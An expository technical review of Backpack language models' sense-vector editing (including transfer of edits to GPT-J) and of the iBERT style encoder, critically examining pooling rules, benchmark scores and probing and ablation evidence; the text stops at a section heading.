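$$\text{loss on the canonical examples} \;+\; \mu \cdot \text{KL}(\text{edited model},\ \text{original model})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the edited model's predictions on general text have moved from the original's, and μ sets how much this counts. All other parameters stay fixed, including the Transformer that computes the mixing weights. One shared network generates all the sense vectors, and changing it would alter every word, so the method stores a separate correction for each chosen vector. Training runs for at most ten passes over the examples, and the group kept the last version still within the limit.

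For a fact, each training step moves a sense vector in the direction

$$\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big(e_{y_t} - \sum_w p(w)\, e_w\Big)$$

where *e* is a word's output embedding, *y*ₜ is the wanted token and *p*(*w*) is the probability the model currently gives to word *w*. The vector turns towards the wanted token and away from the average of what the model now predicts. Senses with more weight in the example move further.

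### From a statement to a changed prediction

One of the statements is "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The tokenizer splits "Nauru" into fragments, including "aur", and "Yaren" into "Y" and "aren". Some senses of "aur" get much more weight in this statement than in ordinary text, so the method selects them, and training turns them towards "Y" and "aren".

Because the mixing weights stay the same, the effect on any later prediction is easy to work out. If Δ*c* is the change to sense vector *c*, the logit of a word *w* changes by exactly

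$$\Delta\text{logit}(w) = \sum_{c} \alpha_c\,(e_w \cdot \Delta c)$$

where the sum covers the edited senses of the tokens in the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises one sense's score for "Y" by 4. In a passage where that sense has a weight of 0.5, the logit of "Y" rises by 2. If "Y" had a probability of 5% and the other logits stay put, it now has 28%. Where the weight is only 0.01, the probability barely moves, from 5% to 5.2%.

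If a text contains no edited token, the sum is empty and the model's output is identical to the original's. Methods that adjust the layers every text passes through can't guarantee this. However, the edit applies to the fragment "aur" rather than to the country, so it also affects any other word whose tokens include "aur".

### Results on the Backpack

The group compared three ways of training the 170-million-parameter Backpack. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, LoRA trains small corrections to some of the weight matrices, and sense fine-tuning changes only the selected vectors. For each task, the group tried 25 random settings per method and chose among them using separate data. The "before" column gives the percentage of test passages on which the original model succeeded, and the other columns give the change in percentage points.

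| Dataset | Before | Full, ε = 0.00001 | LoRA, ε = 0.00001 | Senses, ε = 0.00001 | Full, ε = 0.001 | Senses, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Company | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Temporal | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Stereoset | 76.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Gender | 9.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
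| Hard syntax | 56.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| Average | 29.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

At the strictest limit, sense fine-tuning raised the average success rate from 29.6% to 34.4%, while the other methods barely changed it. Most of this gain came from pronouns and verb forms. Even after training on the right answer, the model's success rate for capitals rose only from 9.9% to 12.5%, and it reached only 18.1% at the loosest limit. So sense fine-tuning is much better at changing the model's preferences among words it already considers than at teaching it new facts.

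The comparison also lacks a specialised fact editor. The group tested one, MEMIT, on Pythia, a family of ordinary Transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. MEMIT changes the middle layers so that a model's internal vector for a subject leads to a new answer. Given only the plain statements, it did worse than LoRA, the best method on Pythia, but it works much better if someone marks which words name the subject. In the largest Pythia model, marking raised its gain at the middle limit from 2.7 to 21.0 points on capitals and from 7.3 to 32.2 on gender. The gains with marking are far larger than any from sense fine-tuning on the same datasets, though the model was also 40 times the size of the Backpack.

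LoRA's good results are consistent with the later paper *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method to training on each edit until the model learns it before starting the next. Fine-tuning became a leading method when they instead trained in ordinary passes over all the edits in small batches, with a better choice of which parameters to tune. LoRA's success against a purpose-built editor leads Hewitt to ask "how much our insight has really gained us".

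### Lending the edits to GPT-J

Few people would want to use a 170-million-parameter model just because it is easy to edit. The group therefore transferred its edits to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which has the same tokenizer. At each step, they add the difference between the edited and the original Backpack to GPT-J's own log-probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{edited}} - \log p_{\text{original}}\big) + \text{constant}$$

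β is set as close to 1 as the limit on the loss allows. GPT-J itself doesn't change. Running two Backpacks takes little more compute than running one, because both use the same mixing weights and only the final sums differ.

GPT-J succeeded on 40.2% of test passages on average before any editing. The gains in percentage points were:

| Limit ε | Full fine-tuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J plus the Backpack's edits |
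|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

The Backpack's edits beat direct editing only at the strictest limit, where they raised the average to 44.3%, compared with 41.2% for LoRA. Most of that lead came from verb forms and pronouns. At the middle limit, LoRA was well ahead on facts. It gained 11.1 points on capitals and 16.6 on chief executives, while the Backpack's edits gained 6.4 and 1.0.

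The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The group tried 10 settings for each GPT-J method and 25 for the Backpack, although they had found all methods very sensitive to the settings. They also ran GPT-J with 16-bit numbers and the Backpack with 32-bit numbers. Lower precision can round away very small updates, which are the only kind the strictest limit permits. The experiment shows that a small model's edits can improve a model 35 times larger, but it is weaker evidence that editing the small model is the better choice.

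### When an edit applies everywhere

A sense edit raises or lowers the scores of the same words wherever the edited token occurs. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that after ordinary editing, a model that learned a fact from a passage may be unable to recall it without the text that preceded it. A sense edit doesn't need that text, but if the model gives the edited sense little weight in a long paragraph about Nauru, "Yaren" will remain unlikely.

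The edit may apply in the wrong contexts, because nothing in the edited vector restricts "Yaren" to questions about capitals. Only the mixing weights can make that distinction, and the model learned them before the edit.

Loss on the hard negatives is a rough measure of the damage from editing. At the loosest limit, sense fine-tuning raised the loss on dictionary definitions of the Stereoset groups from 51.9 to 59.1, and the loss on ordinary sentences with the nouns and verbs from the syntax set from 58.1 to 63.5. Full fine-tuning had almost no effect on either. Sense fine-tuning raised the loss for cities other than the capital only slightly, from 10.8 to 11.0. At the strictest limit, no dataset's loss rose by more than 0.1.

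The gender edits caused no measurable damage at any limit. If a passage has already called a nurse "she", the model can still repeat that pronoun, because the edit changes only the profession's contribution to the sum. So although the edit is the same in every context, the model can still respond to context when other words supply the right evidence.

Ordinary editing methods also overgeneralise. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested GPT-J after edits with ROME, another method for changing facts in Transformers. When the text mentioned the edited subject but the question was about a different relation, the model gave the newly taught answer an average probability of 48.4% and the correct one 3.3%. No one has run this test on a sense-tuned Backpack, so it is unclear which kind of edit overgeneralises more.

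A sense edit also applies in fewer cases than a change of belief would. If a passage describes Nauru without naming it, the edit does nothing. The model also can't reason with the new fact, because the Transformer that computes the mixing weights doesn't take the sense vectors as input. If someone edited a Backpack to associate the United States with a new president, a question about the president's son would raise the score of the president's name, not the son's. *SAKE* (2025) describes similar trouble with two-step questions in other edited models. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that much of an edit's generalisation can come from the model's own ability to combine it with other knowledge. A Backpack could combine the new fact with other knowledge only by first writing the fact into its text and then continuing from there.

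Later research has mostly changed senses for other purposes. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* adapts them to a second language, then freezes them while the rest of the model becomes more fluent in that language. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) boost one sense of a single occurrence of a word, so the change affects only that text. Neither Cruz and Aji nor Skianis and colleagues reran sense fine-tuning, though both groups cite it, so the evidence for it still comes from one small Backpack. Hewitt wrote in his thesis that the fixes Backpacks allow were "simply too low-level" to interest the wider community, and that he thought the design was unlikely to become popular.

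## iBERT: a bidirectional encoder built from sense vectors

The Backpack predicts the next word, so each of its outputs represents only the text before that word. A search engine or a classifier usually needs one embedding for the whole text. Anand and colleagues adapted the design for this purpose as iBERT ("interpretable BERT"), which they presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. iBERT computes an output for every token and pools these outputs into a single vector. Anand and colleagues describe it as a general-purpose encoder, but they trained and tested the whole-text versions on features of writing style, such as formality, sarcasm and emoji use.

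### From the next word to a hidden word

iBERT takes most of its architecture from the Backpack. It has eight sense vectors per token, half as many as the main Backpack, and each is 768 numbers long. As in the Backpack, a Transformer computes the mixing weights α, but the weighted sum for token *i* covers the whole text instead of stopping at *i*. A word's output can therefore include sense vectors of words after it.

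Anand and colleagues call this output a convex mixture, but their diagram shows a separate softmax for each sense index, as in the Backpack, so the output is eight times a convex mixture. The factor of eight doesn't affect cosine similarity.

Predicting the next word would be trivial for a model that already has that word in its input, so Anand and colleagues pretrained iBERT with BERT's method, masked language modelling. This method hides some of the tokens (here 15%) and trains the model to recover them from the rest. A marker usually replaces the hidden token. The marker's sense vectors are the same wherever it appears, so they can't identify the missing word. If "bank" is hidden in "the river bank was muddy", the model has to build its prediction largely from senses of "river" and "muddy".

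For comparison, Anand and colleagues trained an ordinary dense encoder in the same way. iBERT has 171.4 million parameters and the dense encoder 149.7 million, and iBERT takes about 2% longer to run. They trained each model twice, once on texts of up to 128 tokens and once on texts of up to 512. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the hidden token, so lower is better:

| Maximum length | iBERT: final loss | Dense: final loss | iBERT: epochs and time | Dense: epochs and time |
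|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 1.34 | 1.22 | 142 in 101 hours | 36 in 29 hours |
| 512 tokens | 1.29 | 1.09 | 62 in 88 hours | 52 in 94 hours |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right token was 26% for iBERT and 29% for the dense encoder at the shorter length, and 27% and 33% at the longer length. The largest Backpack of 2023 matched its Transformer's perplexity, but iBERT did worse than its baseline despite having 14% more parameters. The gap may be wider for longer texts because mixing fixed vectors is more restrictive when there is more context to use, but the two models' different starting points may also have contributed.

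### What the training account leaves unclear

The paper's main text describes pretraining "from scratch" on about 750 billion tokens, 5% of the FineWeb collection of web pages. According to the appendix, however, all models started from the encoder weights of ModernBERT. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), after training it on 2 trillion tokens. Its base version has 149 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers, which matches the dense baseline almost exactly. So the baseline is probably ModernBERT with some further training, and iBERT is ModernBERT with new parts attached.

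This gives the baseline a head start, because Warner and colleagues had already trained ModernBERT to fill in hidden words. Anand and colleagues first froze the encoder and trained only the other parts, then trained everything together. At 128 tokens, the dense model ended the frozen phase with a loss of 1.36 after 5 epochs, while iBERT, whose sense vectors were trained from scratch, was at 1.69 after 57. Part of the final gap may therefore come from how much of each model was already trained, and we can't separate this from the effect of the architecture using the published numbers.

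The epoch counts are harder to explain. An epoch normally means one pass over the training data, and 142 passes over 750 billion tokens would come to about 107 trillion tokens. Each batch held 99 texts. Even if every text was full length and each of the four graphics processors handled its own batch, processing that many tokens in 101 hours would have required about 5,800 training steps per second, which is not feasible. An "epoch" here must be far smaller than a pass over the data, so it is unclear how much text iBERT was trained on. If it was trained on little, most of its language ability comes from ModernBERT.

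### Three ways to pool the outputs

Pooling turns the *n* token outputs of a text into one embedding. Anand and colleagues tried three rules, and trained a separate model for each setting. It helps to write the part of output *i* that comes from sense index ℓ as

$$o_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, c(x_j)_\ell$$

where c(x_j)_ℓ is sense vector ℓ of token *j*. Mean pooling, their version 1, averages the complete outputs:

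$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell} o_i^{(\ell)}$$

Top-sense pooling, version 2, keeps one sense index per text and discards the other seven. It adds up the lengths of each index's parts and picks the index with the highest total:

$$S_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert o_i^{(\ell)} \big\rVert, \qquad \ell^* = \arg\max_\ell S_\ell, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i^{(\ell^*)}$$

Softmax pooling, version 3, keeps every index but gives more weight to those with high totals:

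$$\pi_\ell = \frac{e^{S_\ell/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{S_m/\tau}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell} \pi_\ell\, o_i^{(\ell)}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the rule favours sense indices with higher totals. For example, three sense indices with totals of 12, 11 and 9 get weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 when τ = 1, and 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28 when τ = 10. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes top-sense pooling. As τ grows, the weights approach equality and the rule approaches mean pooling, up to a constant factor. Anand and colleagues tested τ = 1 and τ = 10. One diagram in their appendix labels the τ = 10 blend "sharpened", but the formula makes it the flatter of the two, as they correctly say elsewhere in the appendix.

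The formula also has a side effect that they don't discuss. *S* is a sum over tokens, so both the totals and the differences between them grow with the length of the text. If the text in the example were ten times as long, with totals of 120, 110 and 90, τ = 10 would give the weights that τ = 1 gave before, and τ = 1 would put practically all the weight on one index. The same model may therefore blend several senses for a short message but use only one for a long document.

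### Splitting the similarity of two texts

Mean pooling preserves the Backpack's most useful property, an output that divides exactly into parts. Swapping the order of the sums gives

$$s = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} w_{\ell j}\, c(x_j)_\ell, \qquad w_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{\ell ij}$$

so the weight of a sense vector in the whole text is its average weight over all the token outputs. These averages still add up to one for each sense index. If someone changes a sense vector by Δ, the embedding changes by exactly *w*Δ for each occurrence of the token.

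Now take a second text with tokens *y*, weights *w′* and embedding *t*. Because both embeddings are sums, their dot product is a sum over all pairs of parts:

$$s\cdot t = \sum_{j,\ell}\ \sum_{r,m} w_{\ell j}\, w'_{mr}\; \big(c(x_j)_\ell \cdot c(y_r)_m\big)$$

Each term belongs to one sense of one token in the first text and one sense of one token in the second.

In a toy model with two senses per word and two coordinates per vector, we can compare the messages "ok lol" and "haha". For sense 0, the weights on "ok" and "lol" are 0.9 and 0.1 in the output for "ok", and 0.3 and 0.7 in the output for "lol", so they average 0.6 and 0.4. For sense 1, the averages are 0.3 and 0.7. "Haha" has only one token, so its weights are all 1. The vectors for senses 0 and 1 are (1, 0) and (1, −1) for "ok", (0, 1) and (−1, 1) for "lol", and (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1) for "haha".

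| Part of "ok lol" | Weight | With "haha", sense 0 | With "haha", sense 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ok, sense 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| lol, sense 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ok, sense 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| lol, sense 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The dot product is 1.70. "Lol" contributes 1.85 and "ok" −0.15, so the messages are similar because of "lol". Two texts of 19 tokens each would have 23,104 terms in iBERT, but a user can sum these into a table of token pairs or an 8-by-8 table of sense pairs. Cosine similarity divides every term by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The terms still add up exactly to the similarity, but removing part of an embedding also changes its length, which rescales the remaining terms.

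Anand and colleagues describe the mean-pooled embedding as decomposable but don't carry out this split, so nobody has shown what such tables look like for real texts. BERT-style encoders also add a marker at the start and end of each text, which could complicate the tables. If iBERT includes these markers in its mixture, they have sense vectors and can receive weight like any other token. The weights of a sense index must add up to one even when that sense isn't relevant to any word in the text, and the model could put the excess weight on the markers. Some of the similarity between two texts would then come from the markers rather than the words.

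Getting a comparable table out of an ordinary encoder takes more work. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) produces a table of token pairs by moving each input step by step from an uninformative reference text to the real one and adding up the effect on the similarity score. According to Opitz and colleagues, the version that sums exactly to the score requires fine-tuning the encoder, while an approximate version works on any finished model.

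However, the method of Möller and colleagues traces each token's influence through the entire network, while iBERT's split starts only after the network has computed the mixing weights. If "not" shifts the weights on other words, the split attributes the effect to those words. iBERT's table takes less computation and needs no approximation, but it doesn't show how each token influenced the weights.

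### Why softmax pooling complicates the split

With softmax pooling, the weight of a sense vector becomes π_ℓ times *w*, and the similarity between the computed embeddings still divides exactly into parts. But editing a part can also change π, because π depends on the lengths of the vectors it multiplies.

Deleting a whole sense index is the easy case. In the example with totals of 12, 11 and 9 and τ = 1, deleting the index with the highest total raises the other two weights from 0.26 to 0.88 and from 0.04 to 0.12. This growth can offset the loss of the deleted part or add to it, so the dot product with another text may not change by exactly the deleted part's contribution. But both weights grow by the same factor, about 3.4, so the growth changes the embedding's length and not its direction. It therefore doesn't affect cosine similarity, which ignores length.

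Smaller edits are less predictable. Suppose someone shrinks the sense vector of a single emoji, and the total of its sense index falls from 12 to 10. That index's weight drops from 0.71 to 0.24, so every other token's contribution through the same index shrinks to about a third, even though those tokens' sense vectors haven't changed. Under mean pooling, their contributions would stay the same. With τ = 10, the weight would fall only from 0.38 to 0.33. Under top-sense pooling, the same edit would select a different sense index and replace the entire embedding.

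### Is the mixture sparse?

Anand and colleagues repeatedly call iBERT's mixture "sparse", which usually means that most of the weights are exactly zero, as in the recoded word vectors of Faruqui and colleagues. But iBERT's softmax never gives a weight of zero, except when a number is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With a text of 19 tokens, 152 sense vectors enter every output. The training objectives they describe don't include a penalty that would push weights towards zero. In the appendix, they compare sharp pooling to an L1 penalty, a standard way of producing zeros, but only as an analogy.

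The weights could still be sparse in a looser sense, with a few large ones and many negligible ones. Softmax often produces such weights, but no one has published a measurement for iBERT, such as the top five sense vectors' share of the total weight. The weights can be concentrated on a few tokens but not on a few senses, because the weights for each of the eight sense indices always sum to one. Hewitt and colleagues wrote more cautiously that context "softly" selects the senses of a Backpack.

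Top-sense pooling does produce real zeros, because it drops seven of the eight sense indices, but it scores worst of the three pooling rules. Sparsity matters to users because a list of 152 contributions is usually too long to read as an explanation, while a list of five is short enough.

### Learning style from triplets

After pretraining, Anand and colleagues trained iBERT on triplets from two collections. Each triplet has an anchor text, a positive text that should end up close to the anchor, and a negative text that should end up further away.

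The style triplets come from *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 40 style features, such as active voice, politeness and number substitution ("l8r"). For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same content, one with the feature and one without. The anchor and the positive share the feature but come from different pairs, so they differ in content. The negative is a paraphrase of one of them without the feature, so the model can't solve the triplet by matching topics. In one triplet for active voice, the anchor says that the writer adored a leather creation by Dolce & Gabbana, the positive is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the negative says that the creation "was adored by me".

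The author triplets are messier. For *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) took them from Reddit. The anchor and positive are by the same author, and the negative is another person's comment from the same conversation as the anchor. This assumes that one author writes in a fairly constant style, while two people in one conversation discuss roughly the same thing. But authors also have favourite topics, so the label mixes style with content.

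For the style triplets, Anand and colleagues used a loss called InfoNCE. In its usual form, with *s* for the anchor's embedding, *s*⁺ for the positive's and *s*⁻ for a negative's, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\gamma\,\text{sim}(s,\,s^+)}}{e^{\gamma\,\text{sim}(s,\,s^+)} + \sum e^{\gamma\,\text{sim}(s,\,s^-)}}$$

where sim is a similarity score and γ sets how much small differences count. The loss falls when the positive is more similar to the anchor than the negatives are. During this training the anchor and the positive share their pooling weights π, which encourages texts in the same style to use the same sense indices.

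Anand and colleagues present their dense baseline, trained on both collections, as the earlier state of the art, StyleDistance, but it only loosely reproduces that model. They attribute InfoNCE to Patel and colleagues, who used a different loss, with a fixed margin between the positive and the negative. StyleDistance also starts from a different encoder, RoBERTa, and uses a much larger set of triplets. The baseline is a good control for the architecture because it shares its starting point with iBERT, but outperforming it does not show that iBERT would outperform StyleDistance.

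### What the three benchmarks measure

Two of the benchmarks have the names of older tests but partly different definitions, and this matters for reading the scores.

In the original STEL test, a model gets two anchor sentences in different styles, say one formal and one informal, and must match two other sentences to them by style. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Anand and colleagues use STEL to mean assigning a text to one of many style labels, 40 from the synthetic data and 5 from the older benchmark. With 40 equally common labels, guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, so a score of 38% is far above chance. They don't explain how they turn an embedding into a label.

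SoC stands for "style or content". Wegmann and colleagues designed the test with one anchor and two candidates. The right answer shares the anchor's style but not its content, and the wrong one is a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. A model that gives more weight to content than style will score close to zero, and RoBERTa without style training scored 5%. Anand and colleagues instead define SoC as the accuracy of distinguishing the two poles of a style, such as formal and informal.

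PAN is a series of public competitions on authorship. The model compares two documents, and its score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a same-author pair a higher similarity than a different-author pair. Random guessing gives 50%. Anand and colleagues average the results over the 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2015 competitions.

### Scores, including the losses

All scores are percentages. STEL and SoC are for the models with a limit of 128 tokens, and PAN is shown for both limits.

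| Training triplets | Test | Dense baseline | Mean pooling | Top-sense pooling | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | STEL | 31.6 | 37.5 | 28.5 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Style | SoC | 91.5 | 92.3 | 88.7 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Style | PAN, 128 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Style | PAN, 512 | 63.5 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Both | STEL | 30.6 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
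| Both | SoC | 88.9 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Both | PAN, 128 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| Both | PAN, 512 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.3 |
| Author | STEL | 27.1 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Author | SoC | 27.5 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Author | PAN, 128 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Author | PAN, 512 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 61.1 |

The STEL gain is iBERT's best result. With style triplets, iBERT using softmax pooling scores 38.3 and the dense baseline 31.6, each with a standard deviation below one point over five training runs. At 512 tokens, iBERT using mean pooling scores 38.9 and the baseline 30.6. Longer pretraining can't explain the lead, because at 512 tokens the two models trained for about the same time. iBERT's extra 22 million parameters might explain some of it. A dense encoder of the same size, or an iBERT with one sense per word, would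 have settled the question, but Anand and colleagues report neither.

Softmax pooling has no consistent advantage over mean pooling. On STEL, softmax pooling with τ = 1 scores slightly higher with style triplets at 128 tokens (38.3 against 37.5) and with both collections at 512 (36.4 against 35.7), but slightly lower with style triplets at 512 (38.2 against 38.9) and with both collections at 128 (38.0 against 38.6). A user who wants similarity scores that divide cleanly into parts can therefore use mean pooling with almost no loss of accuracy.

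The SoC scores drop sharply when the models learn from author triplets alone, to 27.5 for the dense baseline and 8.0 for mean-pooled iBERT. These scores fit the original SoC test. On that test, with sentences for the same 40 features, Patel and colleagues measured 25% for the model that Wegmann and colleagues had trained on author triplets. The scores do not fit the definition in the iBERT paper, because a two-way classifier that scores 8% would score 92% with its labels swapped.

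If the scores come from the original test, relying on topic would lower them, because the wrong answer in that test is the one with the matching content. This would contradict Anand and colleagues' suggestion that the dense model does better here because it uses topic as a stand-in for style, while iBERT keeps the two apart. A score of 8.0 would mean that iBERT preferred content to style in 92% of cases, more often than the dense model did. iBERT's scores above 90 after style training also call for some caution, because 40 of the 45 groups of test sentences come from the same GPT-4 dataset as the training triplets. StyleDistance itself scored 29% on the original test, which has five features and uses sentences written by people.

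On PAN, iBERT does about as well as the dense baseline at 128 tokens and worse at 512. With style triplets and mean pooling it scores 59.5, compared with 63.5 for the baseline. Most of this gap comes from 2013, where iBERT scores 56.0 and the baseline 69.9. In 2015 both models were at chance. Anand and colleagues think the dense encoder benefits more from long contexts because it doesn't separate style from meaning. They also mention that the training triplets were short, with medians of 19 and 24 tokens, but the baseline's were equally short, and it still improved when it could read more of each document. iBERT's highest PAN average in any setting is 61.5. Patel and colleagues reported 64 for StyleDistance.

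All of these tests concern style or authorship. Warner and colleagues tested ModernBERT on document search and language understanding, which is what most people use encoders for, but there are no such results for iBERT. The only published evidence of iBERT's general ability is its masked-word loss, which was worse than the dense encoder's at both lengths.

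## Do iBERT's senses isolate styles? The probing and ablation results

Anand and colleagues argue that iBERT's senses encode different styles, with one sense encoding emojis, for example, and another sarcasm. Benchmark scores can't show this because they evaluate the whole embedding. The evidence comes from two experiments on the version of iBERT that uses softmax pooling with τ = 10. The first tests how well a probe can detect each style from one sense at a time, and the second removes a sense and measures how far the embeddings move.

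### Assigning styles to senses

The experiments use the 40 styles from the GPT-4 sentence pairs of Patel and colleagues. Anand and colleagues report a score they call a "probing activation" for every combination of style and sense. They don't describe the probe, but the scores look like accuracies at distinguishing the two poles of a style. If so, guessing would score 0.5, and all but three of the 320 scores are above that.

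They note which sense scores highest for each style, then sort the styles into groups by "combinatorial optimization", without saying what they optimise. The resulting table covers 21 of the 40 styles:

| Sense | Assigned styles | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emojis, conjunctions, personal pronouns | Surface-level markers |
| 1 | All upper case, text emoticons, long words, number substitution | Orthographic and visual style |
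| 2 | Humour, sarcasm, metaphor, offensive language | Affect and expressive tone |
| 3 | All lower case, misspellings | Textual correctness and noise |
| 4 | Function words, nominalizations | Functional grammar |
| 5 | Active voice, contractions | Syntactic voice and register |
| 6 | Pronouns, common verbs | Pronoun and verbal focus |
| 7 | Determiners, certainty | Grammatical commitment |

The themes are the authors' interpretations of the groups, like the sense labels in the Backpack paper.

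### Removing one sense

To test the assignments, Anand and colleagues take the texts that have a style *x*, such as emoji use, and encode them twice, once normally and once with a single sense set to zero. They compare both sets of embeddings with the average embedding of the texts that lack the style, which they call the negative centroid, μₓ⁻. The distance between a set of embeddings *A* and a centroid μ is the average cosine distance:

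$$d(A,\mu) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\big(1-\cos(a,\mu)\big)$$

This is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. If Oₓ stands for the original embeddings of these texts and Eₓ for the edited ones, the target change is the share of the distance that disappears:

$$\Delta_x = 1 - \frac{d(E_x,\,\mu_x^-)}{d(O_x,\,\mu_x^-)}$$

For example, if removing the sense reduces the distance for emoji texts from 0.8 to 0.4, the target change is 50%. A negative value means the distance grew.

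For side effects, they take the same edited texts and measure their distance from the negative centroid of some other style *y*:

$$\Delta_y = 1 - \frac{d(E_x,\,\mu_y^-)}{d(O_x,\,\mu_y^-)}$$

They consider an edit good if the target style changes a lot and the average change across all the other styles is close to zero.

The published target changes range from 7% for sense 7 to 66% for sense 3, and the average non-target changes range from −11% to 15%. Anand and colleagues conclude that each style is concentrated in particular senses rather than spread over the whole embedding. They describe the side effects as "minimal collateral disruption: a hallmark of localized specialization". They also say users can edit one style without disturbing unrelated ones.

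### Most senses can detect most styles

The full table of probe scores, in the appendix, gives much weaker support for these groups. Here are seven of its 40 rows:

| Style | Assigned sense | Score of assigned sense | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0 | 0.9389 | 0.9389 (senses 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7) | 0.9222 (sense 2) |
| All lower case | 3 | 0.8444 | 0.9833 (senses 6 and 7) | 0.7611 (sense 1) |
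| Misspellings | 3 | 0.8889 | 0.9111 (sense 6) | 0.8389 (sense 2) |
| Number substitution | 1 | 0.9111 | 0.9389 (sense 2) | 0.9111 (sense 1) |
| Contractions | 5 | 0.7000 | 0.8333 (sense 6) | 0.5778 (sense 1) |
| Function words | 4 | 0.7111 | 0.7111 (sense 4) | 0.6944 (senses 1, 2 and 7) |
| Metaphor | 2 | 0.8222 | 0.8222 (sense 2) | 0.6889 (sense 1) |

Six of the eight senses tie for emojis, so assigning emojis to sense 0 is arbitrary. Four of the 21 assignments contradict the probe scores, although the grouping table's caption describes all 21 as the best matches. The table assigns lower case to sense 3, the second worst of the eight at detecting it, and number substitution to the sense that is worst at detecting it. The grouping step may have been meant to spread the styles more evenly. Based on the probe scores alone, senses 2 and 6 would each get 11 of the 40 styles, while senses 3 and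 5 would get one each.

The margins are small even where the assigned sense comes first. Every score is a multiple of 1/180, which suggests that each is the share of 180 questions answered correctly. In 10 of the 40 styles, two or more senses tie for first, and in another 10 the top sense leads by one answer. If the questions were 180 independent sentences, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or five answers.

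The questions may not be independent, either. Patel and colleagues put 90 pairs per style in their training set and 10 in their test set. The 180 could be the number of sentences in the 90 training pairs, most of which iBERT would already have seen. It could also be the number of triplets that the ten test pairs yield (10 anchors × 9 positives × 2 negatives), in which case each score depends on only 20 different sentences.

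Emojis show why so many senses can detect the same style. Every token has a vector for every sense index, so an emoji changes all eight parts of an embedding unless the model gives it almost no weight. If it has a tenth of the weight in some sense, it shifts that part by a tenth of the difference between its vector and the average of the others. A probe with 768 inputs can easily learn to detect such a shift, and probably could even if the sense vectors were random. Emojis, text emoticons, number substitution and all upper case, which leave obvious traces in the tokens, score above 0.91 in every sense.

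A high probe score therefore shows that a sense carries information about a style, but not that it specialises in that style. Removing one sense would probably do little to hide the style. If someone removed sense 0 to conceal emoji use, a probe could still detect emojis just as well from five other senses.

The probes provide little support for some of the labels, such as those for senses 3 and 5. One is supposed to represent "textual correctness and noise" and the other "syntactic voice and register", but their scores differ by at most two answers in 180 for 36 of the 40 styles. The two senses may still have different functions, since they could reach the same accuracy using different information, but the scores don't justify giving them different labels.

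Sense 2 is a better example of specialisation. It leads by 16 answers on positive versus negative sentiment, by 12 on politeness, by 10 on metaphor and by 6 on offensive language. No other sense leads by more than five on anything. Sense 2 is also the worst of the eight at detecting active voice, articles, determiners, prepositions and disfluent sentences. The label "affect and expressive tone" therefore fits it, though it shares much of this information with other senses. Sense 4, for example, scores 0.9056 on offensive language, compared with 0.9444 for sense 2.

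Some styles are hard to detect from any sense. Articles, for instance, score between 0.60 and 0.73. Patel and colleagues point out that nobody can remove all the articles from an English sentence, so the sentences in each pair differ only in how many articles they have.

### Recomputing the ablation table

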